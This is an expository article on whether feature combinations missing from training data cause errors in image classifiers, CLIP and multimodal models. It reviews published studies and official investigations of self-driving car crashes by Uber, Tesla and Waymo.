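### Cars from unseen angles

Waterbirds has only four combinations. Earlier experiments used larger grids to examine how the number of combinations in training affects accuracy on the rest. In *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations* (2020), Madan, Henry and colleagues trained networks to identify both an object and its viewing angle. One of their data sets contains rendered street scenes with five car models at five ranges of angle, which gives 25 combinations. Another contains photographs of six kinds of toy vehicle from six angles. In two more, MNIST digits appear in nine positions and nine sizes, respectively.

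The researchers set aside one cell in each row and column of the grid for testing. They trained networks on larger and larger shares of the other cells but kept the total number of images the same, so networks trained on more combinations had fewer images of each.

In all four data sets, accuracy on unseen combinations rose substantially as the share of combinations included in training grew. Accuracy on new images of the seen combinations fell somewhat, because the network had more variety to learn from the same number of images. A developer who tests only on combinations from the training data could therefore prefer the narrower data set, even though it produces a less reliable model.

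Madan and colleagues also compared two separate networks, one for the object and one for the angle, with a single network that shared nearly all its layers between the two tasks. The shared network did as well or slightly better on seen combinations, but the separate networks did much better on unseen ones. Doubling the shared network's width made little difference, so the separate networks' advantage didn't come from having more units.

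Their explanation is that a network copes with new combinations if some of its units respond to one object from every angle. They measured this with

specialisation = √(S · I), where S = (a − b)/(a + b) and I = 1 − (h − l)

Here a is a unit's average response to the object it responds to most, b is its average response to the other objects, and h and l are its highest and lowest responses to the preferred object across angles. A unit that responds to one car with 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 from three angles, and to the other cars with 0.2 on average, has S = 0.6, I = 0.8 and a specialisation of 0.69. The scores rose as networks saw more combinations and were higher in separate networks. This fits the explanation, but the researchers didn't change specialisation directly to see whether accuracy changed too.

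### More images or more combinations

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, separated the number of images from the number of combinations more systematically. They gave two properties of an image, such as the digit and its colour, n values each, which makes n² possible combinations. The training images included each value in exactly k combinations, so they covered nk combinations and left out the other n(n − k). With ten digits, ten colours and k = 4, the network was trained on 40 combinations and tested on 60 new ones. Other properties, such as position or background, varied freely.

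They trained ResNet-50 from scratch on coloured MNIST digits, simple drawn shapes, rendered objects in a room, and rendered animals in different settings. The network had to name both properties. At each stage of training, they measured accuracy on the unseen combinations, and they kept the version of the network that scored highest. A developer couldn't do this, so the results are somewhat optimistic.

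With n = 3 and k = 2, the network was almost perfect on seen combinations and much worse on the three unseen ones. Its accuracy on digits fell by about 78 points to roughly 22%, below the 33% expected from guessing among three digits. This is probably because the network used colour as a clue. If red appeared in training with the digits 1 and 2 but never with 3, red is evidence against 3, so the network would tend to misclassify a red 3. Accuracy on the other property often fell much less, and in each data set at least one of the two lost only 3 to 17 points.

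More images of the same combinations didn't solve the problem. With n = 3 and k = 1, Uselis and colleagues increased the training set from 7,500 to 30,000 images, and to as many as 120,000 for the drawn shapes, but accuracy on unseen combinations stayed 60 to 80 points below accuracy on seen ones. This is unsurprising because when k is 1, every digit has its own colour, so the network could not learn from any number of images whether shape or colour makes a 3 a 3. In a better test, they used photographs of real objects with k = 2 and again found no benefit from more images.

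Training on more combinations improved accuracy on unseen ones. On coloured digits, with 60,000 training images in both cases, accuracy rose from 66.0% when the network had seen 40% of the combinations to 95.1% when it had seen 80%. The share a model needs varies between tasks. On the drawn shapes, a network that had seen 13 of every 14 combinations was only 80.1% accurate on the rest.

Accuracy on unseen combinations tended to rise with n, the number of values per property, even when k stayed the same. With k = 2, the network sees half of a grid with four values per property but only a fifth of a grid with ten, and it still tended to do better on the larger one. A data set with lower coverage can therefore produce a model that is more accurate on unseen combinations, if the properties take more values.

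Uselis and colleagues then examined the representations that the network's last layer uses. They asked whether a simple classifier could read each property from them if it had examples of every combination, and whether the two properties simply added up. The results fell into three phases:

| Share of combinations seen | Properties readable from the representation | Additive structure | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
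|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 10% | Less than 80% of the time | Little | About chance |
| About 25% to 75% | Almost always | Emerging | 60% to 80% |
| Above 75% | Almost always | Strong (R² above 0.8) | Above 90% on most data sets |

R² is the share of the variation in the representations explained by a sum of separate contributions. In the middle phase, the network has the information it needs about both properties but often still gives the wrong answer on a new combination. Similarly, a Waterbirds classifier can detect the bird but still label the image based on its background.

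### Why two combinations per value can be enough

Uselis and colleagues proved that if the properties add up exactly, a classifier needs to see each value in only two combinations. Let r(i, j) be the average representation of images with value i of one property and value j of the other. The representation is additive, or linearly factored, if

r(i, j) = uᵢ + vⱼ

where uᵢ depends only on the first property and vⱼ only on the second.

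Take an invented grid of three shapes and three colours, with representations of just two numbers. The classifier sees six combinations:

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | (1, 1) | (2, 4) | unseen |
| Circle | unseen | (5, 5) | (4, 9) |
| Star | (8, 1) | unseen | (8, 8) |

To find the blue square, start with the green square, subtract the green circle and add the blue circle:

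(u₁ + v₂) − (u₂ + v₂) + (u₂ + v₃) = u₁ + v₃

The contributions of green and the circle cancel, leaving those of blue and the square. The result is (2, 4) − (5, 5) + (4, 9) = (1, 8). The same method gives (4, 2) for the red circle and (9, 4) for the green star.

The classifier can now identify all nine combinations. The first number is 1 or 2 for squares, 4 or 5 for circles, and 8 or 9 for stars. The second number indicates the colour in the same way.

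On a larger grid, the seen cells form a staircase, and a longer chain of additions and subtractions reaches every unseen cell. For example,

r(1, 4) = r(1, 2) − r(2, 2) + r(2, 3) − r(3, 3) + r(3, 4)

When each value appears in only one seen combination, no two seen cells share a row or a column, so nothing can cancel and no chain can start.

The proof in the paper treats the 2n seen combinations as 2n independent equations, but only 2n − 1 of them are independent, because adding the same amount to every shape's contribution and subtracting it from every colour's leaves all the sums unchanged. This does not affect the conclusion, since the classifier uses only the sums.

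The proof also assumes that no mixture of colour contributions can match a difference between shapes, so that a linear classifier is guaranteed to separate the values. With n values per property, the contributions must span 2n − 1 independent directions. The small example works with two numbers only because its values are well spaced. Uselis and colleagues note that this assumption often holds but can fail as the number of values grows. With 60 animals and 60 settings, the assumption requires 119 directions, while a property such as size may vary along only a few.

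The more serious problem in practice is that even the best networks in the experiments were only approximately additive, and small errors accumulate along a chain. The networks came close to additivity only after training on more than three quarters of the combinations. The proof applies to a classifier that uses an already additive representation, which models pretrained on web data partly have. It therefore doesn't mean that a developer can train a network from scratch on two combinations per value.

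### New pairs and new triples

When images vary in three or more properties, some unseen combinations differ more from the training data than others. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, trained more than 5,000 models on six data sets to measure how much this matters. They define a similarity index c, the number of properties that the least familiar test images share with the closest training image.

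Suppose a network's training data contain no small blue cubes. If they do contain small blue balls, small red cubes and large blue cubes, only the triple is new and c is 2. If they contain no small blue objects, no small cubes and no blue cubes, the pairs are new too and c is 1.

Across the data sets, accuracy mostly fell as c fell, even though the researchers kept the number of training images and combinations the same. On two of the simpler data sets, most models were almost perfect when c was at least 2 but did poorly when it was 1. This supports closing the most general gaps first, which a developer can do using Asudeh and colleagues' maximal uncovered patterns. A missing triple is a smaller concern if all its pairs are present.

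Camposampiero and colleagues confirmed Madan and colleagues' finding that separate networks have an advantage. Using a separate network for each property raised accuracy by an average of 21 points over the best single network, but made the model several times larger. As a compromise, they also tried separating only the first layer, which makes the model at most 16% larger. The table gives accuracy on unseen combinations for versions of the same small network.

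| Data set | One shared network | Separate first layers | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (photographs of objects) | 41.6% | 54.0% | 70.8% |
| I-RAVEN (puzzle shapes) | 11.3% | 66.2% | 76.1% |
| Cars3D (rendered cars) | 33.9% | 43.9% | 46.7% |
| CLEVR (rendered scenes) | 24.7% | 54.3% | 54.0% |

An answer counts as correct only if the network names every property correctly, which makes the figures look low. A network that gets each of four properties right 70% of the time, independently, would score 24%. Better network design reduces the harm from missing combinations but doesn't remove it, since even the best design gave wrong answers for about a quarter to a half of the images.

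### Scenes with several objects

Another proposal is to represent a scene as a list of objects, with one set of numbers for each, instead of as a grid of image patches. Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?*, tested whether such object-centric representations help models handle new combinations. They rendered scenes in three styles and trained models to answer questions about them. In the CLEVRTex style, shape, size and material combine into 192 possible objects. The researchers reserved 20% of these objects for testing and used 80%, 40% or 20% of the 192 in the training scenes, always with 40,000 training images.

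They compared DINOv2, an earlier version of the DINOv3 network that Ahammed and colleagues used, with an object-centric version of it. A smaller or larger second network then read the representation and answered the question. Accuracy on scenes with the reserved objects was as follows:

| Share of objects in training | Patches, small reader | Objects, small reader | Patches, large reader | Objects, large reader |
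|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69.5% | 76.5% | 85.4% | 82.5% |
| 40% | 58.8% | 71.1% | 70.3% | 73.3% |
| 20% | 50.0% | 55.6% | 55.4% | 55.5% |

The number of combinations in training mattered more than the kind of representation. With the large reader, training on 20% of the objects instead of 80% lowered scores by about 30 points for patch representations and 27 for object-centric ones, while the two never differed by more than 3 points. Object-centric representations helped most with the small reader, and they helped much less in the other two styles, by at most 1.6 points. Variety also mattered more than the number of images. Nearly all the models did at least as well with about 16,000 images from the most varied training set as with 40,000 from the next most varied.

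To test whether poor perception alone explained the models' failures, Kapl and colleagues gave the reader the true properties of every object instead of an image. On CLEVRTex, this reader was almost perfect on the reserved objects after training on 80% of the combinations, but it didn't reach 80% accuracy after training on 20%. Even with perfect perception, the part of a model that uses the features has to learn to treat them separately.

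On Super-CLEVR, one of the other styles, models by contrast handled the reserved objects as well as familiar ones, even when 80% of the combinations were missing from the training data. To make the test difficult, the researchers had to cut the share of combinations included in training from its original levels to 10%, 5% and 1%. They suggest this is because Super-CLEVR objects have many properties, some of which matter little for answering the questions.

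### What a white cell predicts

A feature combination missing from the training data predicts failure only if the model has not learned to combine those features. The Waterbirds classifier had not learned to combine them, and it did worse than guessing when the rare groups were missing. Most combinations could be left out of training without harm for the Super-CLEVR models, which had learned to combine features. DINOv3 may have learned this too, since removing all the training evidence for 24 species-attribute pairs barely changed the scores in Ahammed and colleagues' experiment.

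A developer can find out which case applies by repeating the experiment on a small scale, removing a few well-filled cells from the training data, retraining the model, and measuring its accuracy on the images from those cells. If accuracy hardly changes, similar white cells are probably a low priority for new data. If it drops sharply, the white cells deserve attention even though nobody has test images for them. Madan and colleagues' rule of removing one cell from each row and column keeps every feature value in the training data.

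This test provides little evidence about white cells at the edge of the map. A turn sharper than any in the training data is a new value rather than a new combination of familiar ones. No model coped with new values in Camposampiero and colleagues' evaluation, but the test's design largely guarantees that result, because a classifier can hardly learn to give a label that never appears in training. A lane-keeping model doesn't have to label a turn's sharpness, so it may do better.

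It also matters whether a feature predicts the label. In Waterbirds, the background caused errors because it was associated with the wrong kind of bird. If the training data contain no thin, left-tilted fives but many thin, left-tilted sixes, a digit classifier could learn to associate those features with sixes. If thin, left-tilted examples of every other digit are equally rare, the classifier has no such shortcut to learn, and the gap is less likely to cause errors. A developer should therefore count the examples of other classes with the same features before deciding how worrying a gap is.

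## Whether rare pairings predict errors in large pretrained models

Withholding combinations from the training data is impractical for models that learn from hundreds of millions of images, because each experiment would require retraining the model. Researchers can instead count how often two things occur together in an existing model's training data and check whether the model makes more errors on rare pairs. However, nobody controls what such data contain, so rare pairs may also be hard for other reasons.

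Much of this research concerns CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions to represent both as vectors in the same space. LatentDiff also uses these vectors. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares the photograph's vector with the vectors of phrases such as "a photo of a banana", one for each class, and chooses the class whose phrase is closest.

### Telling a rare pair from rare words

A pair of words can be rare in captions just because one of the words is rare. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

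PMI(a, b) = log( p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b)) )

Here p(a) is the share of captions that contain word a, and p(a, b) is the share that contain both words. PMI is 0 if the words occur together as often as they would by chance, and negative if they occur together less often.

Take an invented collection of one million captions:

| Pair | Captions with each word | Captions with both | Expected by chance | PMI |
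|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, road | 20,000 | 40 | 400 | −2.3 |
| Lute, zither | 200 | 40 | 0.04 | 6.9 |

"Cat" and "road" are common words that occur together in only 40 captions, a tenth as many as expected. "Lute" and "zither" also occur together in 40 captions, but they are rare words that usually go together. A simple count would treat the two pairs as equally rare.

PMI is undefined for pairs that never occur together, because the logarithm of 0 is undefined. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) sets the PMI of these pairs to 0, the same value as for pairs that occur as often as expected. This is harmless for finding objects that go together, as that paper does, but it would hide the missing pairs that matter here. Adding 1 to every pair's count keeps PMI defined and gives absent pairs of common words very low values.

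### CLIP's accuracy on rare pairs

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, calculated PMI for word pairs in the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million images from the web. They chose 200,000 pairs in which one word named an ImageNet class and the other named something else a picture could show. Some pairs never occurred together in the captions. A language model wrote a new caption for each pair, and the image generator FLUX.1-dev turned it into a picture. Qu and Xie then tested whether a version of CLIP trained on LAION-400M could identify the ImageNet class in each picture.

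Accuracy was 14 percentage points lower for the 5% of pairs with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest. The reported relative difference of 30% implies accuracies of roughly 33% and 47%. For example, CLIP recognised a music speaker in a picture that also showed a cable, but mistook a speaker with butter melting on it for a joystick.

Qu and Xie also report a correlation of 0.97 between PMI and accuracy. CLIP's answer to a single picture is either right or wrong, so this figure must come from averages over groups of pictures with similar PMI. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers formed these groups. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual pictures, so even a weak trend can produce a correlation close to 1. The high correlation therefore doesn't mean that PMI can predict almost every error.

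The trend is weak for individual pictures, with a correlation of roughly 0.07 if PMI follows a normal distribution. The averages of the top and bottom 5% would then be about 4.1 standard deviations apart, so a 14-point gap means that accuracy changes by about 3.4 points per standard deviation. Right-or-wrong answers with an average accuracy of 40% have a standard deviation of 49 points, and 3.4/49 is about 0.07. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) also found only weak correlations for word frequency and co-occurrence over individual answers in a small language task.

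A developer can therefore expect more errors on rare pairs, but can't use PMI to tell which pictures CLIP will get wrong. CLIP was also wrong about half the time on the most common pairs.

### Errors that come from the pictures

An image generator learns from web images too, so it may draw rare combinations badly. Qu and Xie acknowledge this risk, though they found the generated pictures realistic even for rare pairs. If the generator left out or distorted the named object in 30% of the pictures of rare pairs and in none of the others, accuracy on rare pairs would be 0.7 × 47% = 33%, which would account for the whole gap.

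Other researchers have had to reject many pictures of unusual scenes. For *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) used the same generator to make scenes that contradict common sense, such as a burning ice cube. Five people removed pictures that didn't match their captions and corrected or removed faulty questions, which left 4,698 samples from 18,000 generated images. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) describes similar problems with Google's Gemini. The researchers accepted 89% of its pictures with unusual colours but only 36% of those with unusual numbers of things. Some of the rejected pictures were merely ambiguous or of poor quality.

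Qu and Xie's second experiment avoids most of this problem by using real photographs of the main object. They pasted a generated picture of another object, at most a tenth of the photograph's size, at a random position on ImageNet photographs. Accuracy differed by 10 points between the images with the highest 5% of PMI values and those with the lowest 5%.

All the photographs had something pasted onto them, so pasting alone can't explain this gap. But the pasted objects differed, and some may distract CLIP more than others, whatever the photograph shows. A stricter test would be to paste each object onto photographs of classes it often accompanies and of classes it rarely accompanies, then compare the results for that object.

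### Larger models and further training

Larger versions of CLIP handled rare pairs only slightly better. Qu and Xie tested four versions trained on the same data, and the gap on generated pictures fell from 14.8 points for the smallest to 13.4 for the largest.

Fine-tuning CLIP on photographs with pasted objects reduced the gap on new pasted photographs from 10 points to 1. But it made almost no difference on the generated pictures compared with fine-tuning on ordinary photographs. CLIP may have learned only to ignore small pasted objects, which doesn't help when the second object is part of the scene.

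The researchers also tested LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images and uses CLIP to encode them. They averaged the PMI of all the word pairs in each question and its correct answer. On two public sets of open-ended questions, accuracy was 15 points lower for the 5% of questions with the lowest averages than for the 5% with the highest. The gaps were 10 and 13 points for a version of LLaVA built on OpenAI's CLIP. That CLIP's training data are not public, so the researchers used the same LAION counts.

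Qu and Xie suggest that different web collections lack the same pairs. That may be true, but questions with unusual word combinations may also be inherently harder, which would affect both versions of LLaVA.

### Combinations that CLIP has never seen

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) seem to contradict these results in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*. They tested CLIP on real photographs whose combination of objects never occurred in its training data, although each object did. CLIP had to find the photograph that matched a caption, or the reverse, and the researchers checked whether the right match was among its top ten.

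When CLIP searched for photographs, it did about as well on new combinations as on familiar ones. When it searched for captions, it did slightly worse. How often each object occurred in the training data mattered more. Wiedemer and colleagues combined these frequencies in a geometric mean:

f_avg = (f₁ · f₂ · … · fₙ)^(1/n)

where f₁ to fₙ are the numbers of training images that contain each of the *n* objects. They chose this mean because, if CLIP has to recognise each object separately, its chance of recognising all of them is the product of the individual chances. One rare object therefore has a large effect. Objects with 1,000,000 and 100 training images have a geometric mean of 10,000, whereas their ordinary average is about 500,000.

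Performance rose steadily with this mean across models of different sizes, trained on about 3 million to 400 million images. The researchers conclude that CLIP learns to recognise objects independently of one another, and they advise developers to balance how often individual objects appear in the data.

Differences in definition help reconcile the studies. Wiedemer and colleagues count a combination as new if its full set of objects never occurred together. A photograph of a person, a dog, a bench, a bicycle and a kite may qualify even if every pair of these objects is common. By this standard, 89% to 98% of the photographs in the caption search showed new combinations. Qu and Xie's rare pairs are a more general kind of gap, and Camposampiero and colleagues' experiments suggest that missing pairs do more harm than missing triples.

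Some of the combinations treated as new may have appeared in CLIP's training data. Wiedemer and colleagues count an object only if the caption names it and an image-tagging program finds it in the picture. A training photograph of a dog on a bench with the caption "my dog" therefore doesn't count as an example of a dog with a bench, even though CLIP was trained on an image showing both.

Qu and Xie's count can also be misleading because it is based on captions alone. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) notes that "yellow banana" is a less likely phrase than "green banana", because people tend not to mention what is obvious. A count of captions would therefore underestimate the number of yellow bananas in the pictures, and models recognise such combinations well.

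The tasks also differ. Each object in the caption helps CLIP retrieve the right photograph, whereas in Qu and Xie's tests CLIP has to name one object and the other can interfere. Wiedemer and colleagues also used real photographs, which exclude most of the stranger combinations, such as a muffin balanced on a rifle.

Both results can therefore be true. How often each object appears in CLIP's training data may largely determine its accuracy, while an unlikely companion object makes an error somewhat more likely. The frequency of single words probably doesn't explain Qu and Xie's gap. Pairs with high PMI tend to consist of rare words, such as "lute" and "zither", and CLIP generally does worse on rare objects, so word frequency would have narrowed the gap.

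### The hardest backgrounds for ImageNet classifiers

Researchers can also look for difficult combinations first and then check whether they are rare. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, cut eight kinds of object out of photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. Li pasted the objects onto eight kinds of background and tested 40 ImageNet classifiers that others had trained.

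A pairing gives each of the eight kinds of object a different one of eight backgrounds, so there are 8! = 40,320 possible pairings. Li divided the classifiers into two halves with similar accuracy and used the first half to find the pairing with the lowest accuracy. The worst of so many pairings will look harder than it is on the photographs used to choose it, so the main test used the other half of the classifiers and 1,600 new photographs.

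Average accuracy fell from 50.3% on random pairings to 43.7% on the hardest pairing. These averages cover 14 of the 20 held-out classifiers. Li excluded the other six because pasting objects back onto their original photographs changed the number of correct answers by more than 8 out of 800.

The result shows that different classifiers do poorly on some of the same combinations. It doesn't show that those combinations are rare in the classifiers' training data, because Li counted them in COCO, while the classifiers were trained on ImageNet, in some cases with additional data. The table shows how much accuracy fell for each object and how many of its COCO photographs also contain the background.

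| Object and background | Drop in accuracy on new photographs (percentage points) | Share of the object's COCO photographs with this background |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane, building | 22.9 | 37% |
| Truck, sea | 13.9 | 2% |
| Bus, concrete wall | 6.9 | 19% |
| Cat, grass | 6.4 | 5% |
| Horse, snow | 2.6 | 3% |
| Dog, sky | 1.3 | 18% |
| Train, tree | 0.2 | 60% |
| Car, clouds | −1.8 | 16% |

Airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea account for about 70% of the total drop. When Li removed both objects and both backgrounds, the hardest remaining pairing lowered accuracy by only 3.0 points, with a lower bound of 0.6 points.

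Trucks on the sea fit the idea that rare combinations cause errors, but airplanes with buildings are common in COCO. Clouds and grass each appear in 31% of COCO's airplane photographs, but in tests on the first half of the classifiers, clouds lowered accuracy on airplanes by 4 points compared with a plain grey background, while grass lowered it by 44.

Part of the explanation may be that Li counted any photograph showing a building, even a terminal at the edge of a runway. In the test pictures, the building surrounds the airplane, and that arrangement may be much rarer. The details of a building or a lawn may also make an airplane's outline harder to see, whatever the training data contain. Counting airplanes directly in front of buildings in ImageNet, and comparing the result with other cluttered backgrounds, would help separate these explanations.

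Classifiers with extra training data had smaller drops. On the new photographs, the drop from the average over all 64 combinations was 4.6 points for the five held-out classifiers with extra data and 7.2 points for the 15 trained on ImageNet alone. This may be because the extra data included the missing combinations, or because the five classifiers were more accurate overall. They include the four most accurate in the held-out half, and more accurate classifiers generally had smaller drops. A classifier trained on ImageNet alone had one of the smallest drops, 1.8 points against random pairings.

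### Tests of recent multimodal models

Companies rarely publish the training data of their multimodal models, which take images and text as input, so outside researchers can't count the rare pairs and instead test combinations that are clearly unusual.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid et al., 2026) tested how well 16 models count parts of animals and objects in 554 pairs of generated images. Each pair had one normal image and one showing an unusual number of parts, such as four ears on a rabbit. Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the normal images to 49.5% on the unusual ones. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 fell from 96.9% to 47.5%. People scored 97.5% on the unusual images, so unclear pictures can't explain most of the errors.

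In 77% of the errors on unusual images, the models gave the usual number of parts. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, which suggests that recognising the animal prompts the usual answer. The main tests did not use step-by-step reasoning, but turning it on in four of the models raised their accuracy by only 3.8 points on average.

Rarity alone doesn't explain these errors well. The models gave the usual number of parts about two thirds of the time when a part was missing, but only 22% to 36% of the time when there were extra parts, even though three-legged dogs are surely more common in photographs than three-tailed ones. An extra tail may be easier to notice than a missing leg.

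The effect also varies between subjects. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports that GPT-5's accuracy on counting questions fell from 93.2% on original images to 15.1% on altered ones. But on images from industry, its accuracy was higher on the altered images (85.1%) than on the originals (72.6%).

Tests on unedited photographs show a smaller effect. Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, asked models whether COCO photographs contained objects that seemed out of place, such as a train in an office. GPT-5 found 84% of the large out-of-place objects, compared with 94% of large objects in an ordinary test. Comparing only large objects limits the effect of size. But GPT-5 had helped to choose the out-of-place objects. The researchers gave it a list of the other things in each photograph and used objects that it failed to predict. The test therefore measures how far GPT-5's predictions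 from context lead it to miss objects, and those predictions may not match the frequencies in its training data.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller open model, on 600 questions of this kind. Its F1 score rose from 79.6 to 82.8 out of 100 on new photographs and by 3 points on AMBER, a separate test of objects, attributes and relations. This training therefore carried over better than Qu and Xie's pasted objects did. The researchers don't report a comparison with training on 600 ordinary questions, which would show whether the unusual combinations caused the gains.

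## Failures of deployed systems on unusual combinations

Companies that build self-driving cars also keep their training data private, but after a crash or a traffic violation, investigators can often obtain a record of the drive. In the US, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and recommends changes, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and oversees recalls. Their reports describe what a car's software detected and how the car responded. They rarely describe the training data, so a failure in an unusual situation doesn't prove that the data lacked examples of that situation.

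### A woman pushing a bicycle away from a crosswalk

At about 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road more than 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk. Pedestrians, bicycles and night-time roads are all common, but they rarely occur together in this way. NTSB used the car's logs to reconstruct how the software classified her:

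| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
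| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software in the Uber test vehicle that struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 never classified her as a pedestrian. The National Transportation Safety Board attributes this to her crossing where there was no crosswalk, because the system's design did not account for people who cross elsewhere.

The wrong labels did so much harm because the software was designed to discard an object's past positions whenever its class changed. The software predicted an object's path from those positions and from a typical goal for its class, such as continuing along a lane. Without the past positions, it kept predicting that the woman would stand still or move along the next lane, although she was walking across the road. If it had kept them, it might have predicted the crossing even with the wrong label. Uber later changed the software to keep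 past positions.

A correct prediction would have left time to stop. According to the NTSB's figures, the car was about 48 metres away 2.6 seconds before impact, and immediate braking within the software's limits would have stopped it in about 42 metres. The software did not detect the danger until 1.2 seconds before impact, and it then waited a second before braking, a delay Uber had added to prevent needless emergency stops. It was also designed not to brake hard when that would only soften a collision.

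The human operator was looking down, with a television show streaming on her phone, until about a second before impact. Uber's software had disabled the car's original emergency braking system, made by Volvo. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

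The logs that Uber gave the NTSB cover the drive but not the software's training data, so they don't show whether people pushing bicycles were rare in that data.

The case also shows that a record without pedestrian collisions can be weak evidence of safety. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and none of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode involved hitting a pedestrian. But the cars may have encountered someone crossing there at night on very few of those trips. The city counted 66 pedestrians in 24 hours on a nearby stretch of the road, and NTSB suspects that a musical event had raised the number.

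### A trailer crossing the road

*CIT4DNN* cites a fatal Tesla crash as an example of a failure on a rare input, a white trailer against a bright sky. Tesla gave a similar explanation, but the official investigations describe a more general weakness.

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a truck turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S. The Tesla's driver was using Autopilot, which controls steering and speed but requires constant supervision. The car struck the side of the trailer at 74 mph without braking, and the driver died. Tesla's explanation was that the white trailer was hard to see against a bright sky. A witness told the NTSB that sun glare was not a problem, and the sun was high and behind the car. This doesn't rule out Tesla's explanation, because a white trailer can be hard to see against a bright sky even without glare.

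According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), however, the chip that processed the camera images relied on a large data set of vehicles seen from behind. The side of a trailer was not a "true" target in that data set, which suggests that a dark trailer under a grey sky could have caused the same failure. The report is a rare official description of a gap in the data behind a deployed system. The data lacked a single feature value, the side view, rather than a combination of familiar values.

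Adding side views to the data set would probably not have been enough, because the automatic braking system normally required the camera and the radar to agree, and Tesla had designed the radar to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. NHTSA found no defect, because the braking system was meant to prevent rear-end collisions. None of the dozen manufacturers it surveyed had designed their systems to brake for crossing vehicles, and a Mercedes it tested alongside a Tesla didn't respond effectively to them either.

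The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's overreliance on Autopilot. It also criticised Autopilot's design, which let the Tesla driver stop paying attention for long periods.

The NTSB describes a similar crash in Florida on 1 March 2019, in which a Tesla Model 3 using Autopilot struck the side of a semitrailer crossing a highway. CFJC Today's *NTSB* (2019) reports that neither the driver nor Autopilot stopped for the trailer in either crash. The weakness had been publicly known for more than two years before the 2019 crash.

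### A pickup truck towed at an angle

The robotaxi company Waymo reported a clearer example of a failure on a rare combination. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A driverless Waymo car came up from behind and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

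Waymo's software detected the pickup but predicted its motion incorrectly. Waymo (2024) attributes the error to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the truck towing it. A vehicle usually moves in the direction it faces, and the software may have relied on this too heavily.

Pickups, tow trucks and vehicles at an angle are all familiar, but Waymo describes this arrangement of them as exceptionally rare. The case doesn't establish that the training data lacked it. Waymo's own account is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which covers 444 vehicles and lists the cause as "not reported". The report describes the remedy only as new software, so outsiders can't tell whether Waymo added training examples or changed a rule.

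The failure rate is uncertain too. Two failures in two known encounters give a Wilson interval with a lower bound of 34%, and even that is too high because both cars met the same pickup. The public record also leaves out any similar encounters that ended well.

### Stopped school buses

Stopped school buses are common, but Waymo cars have repeatedly and illegally driven past buses with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after one such incident. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and the agency judged it very likely that similar incidents had already occurred.

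Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the affected cars stopped or slowed for a school bus as they should, but then moved off too early. Waymo had programmed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. After a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

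The fault was mainly in prediction and planning. Waymo's cars had responded to the bus, but the software prioritized clearing the way over waiting. More training photographs of school buses would probably not have corrected that. Waymo finished installing new software on 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a later violation in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a bus and prompted a remote human assistant to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The bus's lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, but the assistant answered "No" and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

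The assistant made the immediate error. However, the car's request for help suggests that the software could not determine the state of the signals with enough confidence, so perception may have contributed. The same feature combination can therefore lead to failures with different causes, and fixing one cause may leave the others in place.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had completed the fix. The Austin school district alone had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo said it had improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. The NTSB investigation is still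 open.

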